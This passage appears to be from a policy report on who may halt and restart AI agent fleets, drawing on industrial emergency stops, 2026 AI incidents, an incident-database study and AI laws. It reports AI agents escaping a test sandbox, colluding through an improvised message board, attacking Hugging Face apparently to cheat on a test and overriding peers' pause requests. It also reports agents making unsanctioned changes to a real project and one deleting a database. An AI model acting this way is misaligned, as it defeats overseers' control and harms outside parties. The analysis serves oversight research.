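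Neither platform had a fault of its own. Both had lost contact with Piper, stopping would cost money, and a manager could hope that Piper's crew would get the fire under control. An earlier shutdown would not have saved everyone, because the pipelines already held large amounts of gas under pressure and caused the worst of the fire when they burst. But it would have kept the two platforms from adding oil to a system that was already leaking. Cullen recommended that the operators of connected platforms agree on emergency procedures and test them jointly.

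The wholesaler's cloud company could easily make the same mistake as Claymore's manager. Its servers would be working normally and the wholesaler would still be paying, so the company would have little reason to interrupt the service unless the two firms had agreed in advance when it should.

### Who may stop a refinery

California wrote a new safety rule for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Under the rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury. They may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut down all or part of a process. That operator may order the shutdown because of a safety hazard.

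Refineries limit who can stop a process because an abrupt stop can be dangerous. A running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in balance, and operators may have to shut it down in a particular order. The rule therefore requires written procedures that specify when an emergency shutdown is necessary and who will carry it out.

The rule makes stopping the normal response to a leak. Before employees may work near the leak, the refinery must isolate the leaking equipment or shut down and depressurise the process. It may skip both steps only if it has defined another way of handling leaks that is at least as safe. The refinery must therefore make its case for continuing before the emergency, when there is time to examine it. A deployer could do the same for agents by listing in advance the few tasks that may continue during an alarm, such as the hospital deliveries.

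Restarting after an unplanned shutdown requires a safety review before hazardous material goes back into the process. The review must confirm that the equipment is fit to run, procedures are in place and affected staff have the necessary training. Employees who know the process, including an operator who currently works in the unit, must take part in the review but do not have a veto.

Regulators are revising the rule in response to a legal settlement with the state's oil lobby, LAist reports. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025) would specify that employers do not have to accept employee representatives' recommendations. The department held a hearing in January 2026, according to its page *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*. A union-backed bill would have written stop-work procedures into state law, but it moved to the legislature's inactive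 file that August, CalMatters reports.

### Whether people use the right to stop

Refineries must document every recommendation to shut down and every shutdown made under the operator's authority. The state can ask for these records, so it could count how often workers use their rights. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that people often don't use a right to stop.

Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and try again if the approach is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast or too high. Perez cites a 2017 study for the Flight Safety Foundation which found that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. These pilots have the authority, training and controls to abandon the landing. But most unstable approaches still end in a normal landing, so pilots may learn from experience that they can safely ignore the rule. The wholesaler's staff could learn the same lesson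 from odd orders that turn out to be harmless.

In a 2010 survey by the RAD Group, more than 2,600 employees in several industries said they intervened in only about two in five of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. The figure is only a rough guide, because the company sells training in how to intervene and people may misremember what they did. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, a 2018 study by Weber and colleagues, examines what helps and hinders workers in stopping a job.

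Publicity may make people more likely to use an emergency stop. In February 2026 a man fell and became trapped on an escalator at a Boston-area station, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, but a deployer could easily remind its staff where the stop control is and that they will not be punished for using it in good faith.

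### A stopped train that ran away

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air slowly leaked out, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

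Shutting down the burning locomotive was sensible, but the running engine had been helping to hold the train in place. Canadian and US regulators responded with new rules on securing unattended trains. Software can have similar hidden dependencies. If the program that runs the wholesaler's agents also cancels duplicate orders, shutting it down would stop new purchases but leave existing duplicates uncancelled. An emergency plan should therefore define a safe state for the system, and someone should check that the system has reached it.

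Passenger trains show another way to limit unsafe halts. On modern trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform so that passengers do not have to get out in a tunnel. Passengers still need to know that someone has heard them. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London and passengers pulled the alarm. When they saw little or no response and could not open the doors, about thirteen climbed out onto the track. A supplier who reports absurd orders should likewise get an immediate reply, even if the wholesaler needs longer to decide what to do.

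### Halts across many firms

Conficker, a malicious program that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Every day the infected machines generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions from the program's authors. Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a voluntary working group, in which no member could order the others to take part. The group registered or blocked the addresses before the program's authors could use them.

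Conficker's creators worked to defeat the halt, a problem that does not arise with aircraft or oil platforms. They released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread across the national domains of more than a hundred countries. The working group persuaded registries around the world to help block these too. In April 2009 the creators sent out an update anyway, through direct connections between infected machines. In its own review, the group concluded that it had largely kept the creators from using the network but had failed to clean the infected computers. Members therefore had to keep renewing the halt, because the machines would have looked for instructions again as soon as the blocking stopped.

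Of these cases, this one most resembles a fleet of agents that resists being stopped, although here people did the adapting. It suggests that volunteers can organise a halt across dozens of firms and countries. But they had weeks to do so, and the wholesaler's agents could spend a very large sum in the time it takes to arrange a conference call.

A more recent halt relied on a few large platforms instead. In August 2025 hackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a chat service sold by the software company Salesloft, and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's researchers estimated the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that connected Drift to Salesforce, without waiting for each customer to agree. Google later disconnected Drift from Google's workplace software, and Salesforce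 disconnected Salesloft's other products as a precaution. Salesforce reconnected those products on 7 September but left Drift disabled.

The platforms could act this quickly because they controlled the credentials that Drift's access depended on. Customers whose data was safe also lost the service, and the revocation could not recover data the hackers had already copied. An outsider could halt a fleet of agents in the same way. If the wholesaler's forty suppliers all took orders through one online marketplace, the marketplace could protect all forty at once by blocking the wholesaler's credentials, without knowing anything about the agents.

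### Who starts a halt and who ends it

The table sets out who could halt and restart each system.

| System | Who could halt it | Trigger | Cost of a halt | Who could restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | National operations manager | Hijackings and crashes | Hundreds of thousands of stranded passengers | Transportation secretary, after security checks |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Aviation regulators, each in its own airspace | Two similar crashes | Twenty months out of service in the US | The same regulators, after corrections |
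| Knight Capital | Its own staff | None defined | Lost trading | Knight |
| US share trading | Exchanges, automatically | A set fall in prices | Investors cannot trade | Exchanges, after a set time |
| Platforms linked to Piper Alpha | Each platform's manager | The manager's judgement | Lost production | The platform's operator |
| California refinery | Operator in charge, often on a worker's recommendation | A process safety hazard | Lost production and a risky shutdown | The refinery, after a safety review |
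| Conficker | Voluntary group of firms | Daily lists of addresses | Constant work by many registries | Nobody, while machines stayed infected |
| Salesloft Drift | Salesloft and the platforms it connected to | Stolen tokens | Uninvolved customers lost the service | The platforms |

In aviation and refining, one person or agency can stop the system on incomplete evidence, but restarting it requires checks and sometimes approval from someone more senior. How many people may stop a system depends largely on how dangerous it is to stop. Anyone may stop an escalator, but a train passenger between stations can only alert the driver, and a refinery worker who sees a hazard can only recommend a shutdown. Pausing the wholesaler's buying agents is closer to stopping an escalator, so many employees could safely have that right. Shutting down the whole program is closer to stopping a refinery, so fewer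 people should have the right to do it.

A larger halt does not necessarily need a more senior person to order it. Sliney, a mid-level manager, stopped every civilian flight in the country, while it took a national regulator to ground a single model of aircraft, the 737 MAX. This was probably because Sliney had less time. More hijacked planes might have crashed within minutes, whereas regulators had days to consider the 737 MAX. Most emergencies involving AI agents will be more like Sliney's, with little time to decide.

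Stock market halts are an exception to the rule that restarting requires proof of safety, because trading resumes after a set time. A timed restart might also suit a brief automatic pause that gives staff time to look at a surge in orders, but it would be a poor way to end a halt caused by a known fault.

A halt can also end because a court finds it too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension because the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Nobody had to show that the other rigs were safe. The government then replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An official who halts every customer's agents because one fleet has gone wrong could face the same objection, and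 evidence that the other fleets share the fault would strengthen the official's case.

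## How AI systems have been stopped so far

AI agents have a much shorter history of emergencies than aircraft or refineries, but a few cases from 2026 are documented well enough to show who noticed the problem, who could stop it, how long that took and who let the system start again. Driverless taxis add some experience of stopping physical fleets. Perez has also coded more than a thousand earlier incidents to find out how often anyone stopped the AI system involved.

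### OpenAI's early warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards and was running them as agents in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. According to an outside investigation that Perez cites, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack.

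OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call correctly traced it to the cyberattack test, whose agents were leaving one another messages in a shared software store, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Suspicious behaviour may have looked less alarming in a hacking test than elsewhere.

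The agents then overloaded the store, which crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. The responders took it offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running early on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

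The halt on 5 July worked, but the restart undid it within about a day. Responders had fixed the faults they found in the store. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although the team in May and the on-call staff in June had both seen it. Consulting both groups before the restart, much as California's refineries must consult their operators, might have been enough to reveal this. OpenAI's report does not identify who approved the restart.

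### The victim stops the attack

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday 11 July. Several of the company's security tools raised alerts, but their priority was too low for staff to connect them during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents' last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access.

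Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible. It could act anyway because it controlled every system it was trying to protect.

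Investigating the attack was harder than stopping it. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct what happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. A victim may therefore need an AI provider's help to understand an incident, even if it can stop the harm by itself. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a suitable model ready before an emergency.

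The halt protected only Hugging Face. The agents kept running at OpenAI and spent the next six days attacking OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time but did not know they had attacked anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

### Ten days to find every copy

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the software store. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a server and created a new administrator account.

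The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some because its attacker had used them. This was how OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's team with detecting and stopping the activity on their own systems.

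Responders still had work to do after stopping the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the store that the agents had used for messages. Later that day OpenAI blocked the test from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the same family of internal models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it found one more version from that family still in use and shut that down too. Although OpenAI owned the models and ran the test, it took ten days to find everything. A deployer could save time by keeping an up-to-date list of its agents, their accounts and the tasks they have scheduled.

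The agents had also been telling one another to stop and start. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed to be outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents ignored their peers' requests to pause. This is another reason for something outside the agents to enforce a halt and control who may end it.

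Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decision not to stop the test on 27 June, the shutdown on 5 July and the response on 19 July. The times of these events probably come from computer logs and are likely accurate. OpenAI's explanation of why its staff did not act sooner has had less outside scrutiny.

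### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI made wider use of monitors that examine an agent's written reasoning and actions while it works. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within thirty minutes that the alarm is false.

On 27 June the people on call considered whether they needed to stop the test and decided that they did not. Under the new rule, if the alert counted as severe, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alarm was false. They could not have shown this, because they had already confirmed what the agents were doing.

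The rule would also have helped on 19 July, because a pause thirty minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, before the agents reached the secrets or the server. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. A different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect.

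The delay before staff have to pause anything could be close to an hour rather than thirty minutes, because OpenAI aims to notify them within thirty minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if staff don't answer, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. It is also building a control that can halt all tests or all agents of a given type, much like the group commands the wholesaler needs.

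The rule is easier to follow in research than in a business. A needless pause delays OpenAI's experiment, but at the wholesaler it could leave shops without food. Waiting thirty minutes could also do more damage at the wholesaler, since 300 agents each placing one bad order a minute would send out 9,000 before the deadline. The wholesaler could instead pause its buying agents as soon as a serious alarm sounds, then give staff thirty minutes to decide whether the alarm was false.

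OpenAI has been less specific about how a pause ends. It promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but neither of its August publications names those people. It has been deciding separately for each type of work whether to restart, with new restrictions on network access and more monitoring as conditions. In late August, some research was slowly resuming, but OpenAI's largest planned training run of its kind remained on hold.

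### One hour at the UK AI Security Institute

Agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also attacked outsiders that July. The institute had run 122 attempts at two cyberattack exercises with models including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After an alert, staff quickly found that one agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project.

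AISI declared a security incident on the evidence of one bad run. It stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had terminated every run and isolated the relevant machines. Over the following hours and days, its staff reviewed all 122 attempts using automated scans and expert analysis. They identified 19 cases of unsanctioned action across ten attempts, and the other 112 had apparently gone as intended.

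Both AISI and OpenAI controlled the agents and the machines they ran on, yet AISI took one hour to stop its agents and OpenAI took more than five. AISI may have been faster because its staff had found an agent acting against a real outside project, which left little to debate, while OpenAI's alert concerned odd activity inside its own network. AISI's staff may also have been readier to assume their incident was serious because OpenAI had disclosed its own only days before.

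However, AISI counts the hour from the alert. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison, dates the unsanctioned activity to 25 to 28 July, so agents may have been acting against outsiders for some time before anyone noticed. The attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real-world harm. If they had succeeded, a quick halt after a late alert might have been much less useful.

### A narrow order that stopped two models for everyone

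In June 2026 the US government stopped two AI models, although no fleet of agents had malfunctioned. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June, after someone had demonstrated a way around these filters, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees.

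The order covered only some users, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had ninety minutes to take Fable down. A provider that may have to cut off one customer, one country or one kind of task therefore needs to build a way to do so beforehand.

The government justified the halt by citing the demonstrated bypass, but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The order has not been published, and the government has not stated its legal basis.

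The restart was more orderly. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, the government checked it, and users regained access in stages. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. OpenAI, by contrast, restarted its tests on 7 July, two days after shutting down the software store and before the people in charge understood what had gone wrong. The Anthropic case supports having an outsider check a specific fix before a restart, although it shows how long customers may have to wait.

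Deployers had no say in the halt or the restart. If the wholesaler's agents had been using Fable 5, they would have lost it on a Friday with at most ninety minutes' notice, and all their work would have stopped, including deliveries to hospitals. Staff who can do the most important tasks by hand, or a second model that can take over, would help.

### A database deleted before anyone could react

In 2026 an AI agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, a software company. No one could have intervened in time, so it made no difference who had the authority to halt the agent. Even a limit much shorter than OpenAI's thirty minutes would not have helped.

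In such cases, protections have to be in place before the agent acts. A company can withhold from its agents any credential that permits deletion, require a person to approve deletions, or keep backups where the agents cannot reach them. A halt is still worth ordering afterwards, because the agent may go on to delete more. Responders have a much better chance of limiting the damage with the wholesaler's agents, because those losses build up over minutes or hours.

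### When a stopped car is the hazard

Driverless taxis are in some ways the closest physical equivalent of a fleet of AI agents, because one company runs many vehicles on the same software, can direct them centrally and may find that they all have the same fault. Uber suspended its own testing programme in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and California suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021. These halts were simple to order because the company or the regulator had clear authority over the whole programme.

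On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Staying there would have been safer, but the software misclassified the collision and tried to pull over to the side of the road, a procedure designed to bring the taxi to a safe state after a collision. The taxi dragged her about six metres, which made her injuries worse.

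California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks later, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days after that. The department said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Whether Cruise had properly shown officials the video of the dragging was disputed, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that omitted the dragging. The regulator had the authority it needed, but it relied on evidence from the company whose cars it might suspend. BP's misleading figures for the oil leak caused a similar problem.

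The state could restore the permits once Cruise convinced it that the cars were safe. Cruise later returned to some cities with people behind the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before driverless service resumed in California. A halt that lasts until the operator proves its system safe can become permanent for commercial reasons.

Waymo's driverless cars stopped too readily in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. The cars are designed to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but that so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and blocked traffic.

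Waymo suspended the service that evening and had cars pull over and park before returning them to its depots. It resumed service the next day. Ordering every car to stop where it was would have made the congestion worse and could have blocked fire engines. The wholesaler might likewise need to let an agent finish or undo a partly made change to a delivery schedule before stopping it.

The backlog at Waymo is also a real example of fan-out failing when many machines need help at once. Its remote workers could evidently handle the usual flow of requests, but not the number that arrived during the power cut.

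### How often anyone stops an AI system

Perez looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding method and coded the remaining 1,400, then excluded 187 in which AI had been incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. It carried on, or the harm ran its course. The table shows what happened in the other 241.

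| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency or executive ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system worked | 32 |

People in institutions made seven of every eight stops. Some acted quickly. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of it starting to post racist messages. But a court or regulator may need weeks, which would be too long to stop a fleet that does its damage overnight.

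It can be hard to distinguish a stop from a later reaction. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, and therefore recorded no stop when a shopping centre took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a child. Perez did count Uber's suspension of testing after the death in Arizona, although both organisations withdrew machines after someone was hurt. Another reader might classify some of these cases the other way.

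The database also gives no reliable rate for AI in general, because it covers only failures that became public. Someone who quietly stops an agent before it does any damage is unlikely to appear in it. OpenAI's shutdown of its software store on 5 July might never have become public if the agents had not attacked Hugging Face a few days later. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or later, and visible harms such as deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) are more likely to be reported than private losses. The 80% figure applies to these incidents, and the proportion among all failures could be quite different.

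### Coding by two language models

Perez had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify every incident using written instructions fixed in advance. Neither had access to the other's answers. For each incident they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez resolved their disagreements under set rules and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agentic systems or physical harm.

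In 80% of the incidents, the two systems agreed about what had stopped the AI, but they agreed about whether a stop had been possible in only about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for what stopped the AI and 0.32 for whether a stop was possible. Perez points out that kappa looks low when most cases fall into one category, as they do with "no stop". This is a weaker explanation for the second score, because those answers were spread more evenly.

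Separate models can make the same mistake, so agreement between the two systems did not guarantee a correct answer either. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, choosing mostly difficult or serious ones, and changed the coding in five. The error rate in ordinary cases is probably lower.

### Missing authority and missing technology

Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez found none in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional power to use them or require their use. In the other 126, somebody would first have had to build the technology.

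How AI systems have been stopped depends heavily on the type of system. Perez called a system agentic if it pursued a goal over several steps and acted on the world with little supervision, a definition that includes driverless cars and patrolling robots. The table is calculated from Perez's figures.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Available stop not used | Authority missing | Technology missing |
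|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Overall, missing authority was much more common than missing technology, but among agentic systems, 5 cases lacked authority and 30 lacked technology. The overall result depends partly on a rule for coding deepfakes and similar material. When AI-generated content spread through online platforms, Perez's coding instructions were to classify the gap as legal, because what was mainly missing was a duty to remove the content and a remedy that worked across borders. Perez also acknowledged in the instructions that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance. Someone who gave that limitation more weight would reclassify many cases from missing authority to missing technology. Perez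 has no measure of how well the two AI systems agreed on whether authority or technology was missing.

The result for agentic systems depends less on deepfakes, but it is based on only 35 incidents. Of the 30 with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. Like the security robot that hit the child, many of these machines probably could not detect a hazard in time. Only six incidents involved software agents, which is too few to conclude that a company like the wholesaler would usually lack the technology to stop its fleet, especially since revoking a credential requires no new technology.

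In 47 of the table's 82 incidents that nobody stopped, people had a way to stop the system but did not use it. That is more than the number in which authority or technology was missing, combined. OpenAI's staff also left an available stop unused on 27 June, and most airline pilots do not abort unstable approaches. Perez warns that it is sometimes unclear whether a stop was unused or absent, and that the classification of autonomy was among the least reliable.

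Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for the rest. The difference remained after Perez accounted for the type of harm. Institutions may be more wary of systems that act on their own, or those systems may be more dangerous. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise taxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The data predate the attacks by OpenAI's and AISI's agents. Adding those attacks would hardly change the totals, because the database counts incidents and an attack by 700 agents would count the same as one taxi driving away from the police.

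## Who has the legal power to halt AI agents today

A company can normally halt its own agents at any time. It is much less clear who can force it to, or halt them against its wishes. Perez surveyed forty documents that govern AI, including statutes, executive orders, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven.

The seven documents are the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Perez counted a document if it lets a public authority order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires a system to be built so that someone can halt it. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean law provide a way to stop a running system. The other four work by suspending a service, ending a licence or ordering an operator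 to stop a violation.

The proportion depends on what counts as a document. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem and contain no stop requirement. Counting those thirteen as one would make the result seven out of twenty-eight. Perez also left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes, and some of those contain clear powers. Texas, for example, must suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operating condition. Courts and government bodies ordered 99 of the 241 stops in Perez's incident data, probably mostly under laws not written with AI in mind.

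Company policies do little to fill the gap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to delay or withhold a dangerous model, but Perez found nothing in their frameworks about halting one that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 standard goes somewhat further by requiring developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off a feature, and how long the change would take to reach every user.

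### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides the task of stopping a system among five parties. Four of them have powers or duties over "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure. The fifth, the European Commission, deals with the general-purpose models that many systems share.

| Party | Articles | Power or duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human overseer | 14 | Can interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, which the provider must build | No public authority can order the overseer to press it |
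| Deployer | 26(5) | Must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk | Covers only its own use |
| Provider | 20 | Must correct a system that breaks the rules, if necessary by disabling or recalling it | The provider makes the first judgement |
| National authority | 79 to 83 | Can require correction, withdrawal or recall | Usually follows an evaluation, and the operator may have up to fifteen working days |
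| European Commission | 93 | Can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Affects everyone who uses the model |

A national authority can order an operator to halt a running AI system only because the EU AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that deployers already use. If the operator does not act, the authority can impose restrictions itself. The European Commission can fine a model provider that ignores its demand up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

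Perez points out that the Act sets the order in which these parties must inform one another, but not in which they must act. A deployer that suspends use of a system must tell the provider and the authority, and a provider that takes corrective action must tell its distributors and deployers. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The stop button must bring the system to "a safe state", which the Act does not define.

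The deployer's duty is weaker than it looks because the deployer monitors the system against the provider's instructions and often has no independent way to find faults that those instructions miss. A deployer can also unexpectedly become the provider, legally, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The company that trained the model may still be running it, but it then owes the new provider mainly the information and technical access needed to show that the system meets the rules. The legal duty to stop the system can therefore pass to the firm that is less able to stop it.

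The wholesaler's agents would probably fall outside most of these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary stock purchasing, so Article 26 would not require the wholesaler to suspend its agents, and Article 14 would not require the provider to supply a stop button. The Commission could still act against the model, but withdrawing it from every customer would be far out of proportion to one bad price feed.

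Even for high-risk systems, the duties may not yet apply. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set most of these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has the most direct power to order an emergency halt. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The article dates from 2020, before today's AI agents existed.

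This power has two weaknesses. Dozens of officials could make the request, and each could address it to several parties, so two agencies might send conflicting requests to two firms while a third assumed that somebody else was in charge. The law also does not require anyone to build the shutdown function, and the science minister can only recommend it. A provider that never built one might therefore have good cause for not complying.

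Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, added no comparable power. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation. The act mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement such a shutdown.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, allocates responsibility more completely than any other national law in Perez's survey. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must notify the authorities and must fix the system, suspend it temporarily or recall it. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall "when necessary", without first showing that the company failed to act. Systems already running when the law took effect have at least a year to comply, but in the meantime the authorities may have them suspended if they determine that the systems risk causing serious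 harm. This transitional power is unusual because it lets the state act on its own assessment before anything has gone wrong.

The Korean and Vietnamese powers would both be awkward to use on the wholesaler's fleet. A Korean official could intervene if the buying agents disrupted hospital deliveries enough to endanger patients, but probably not just to prevent the wholesaler from losing money. A Vietnamese agency would have to decide whether a night of absurd orders counted as a serious incident.

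China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Newer rules on AI that imitates human interaction, in effect since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Perez found no other law in force that requires anyone to preserve anything during a halt.

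### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US federal law gives an official the power to halt a running AI system as such. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), House bill H.R. 9917, would create that power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse.

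The bill would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others, if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The wholesaler would not qualify, though its provider might. A cloud company that sells access to other firms' models might qualify if it earned enough from them.

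The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules within 90 days requiring these companies to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also consider gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

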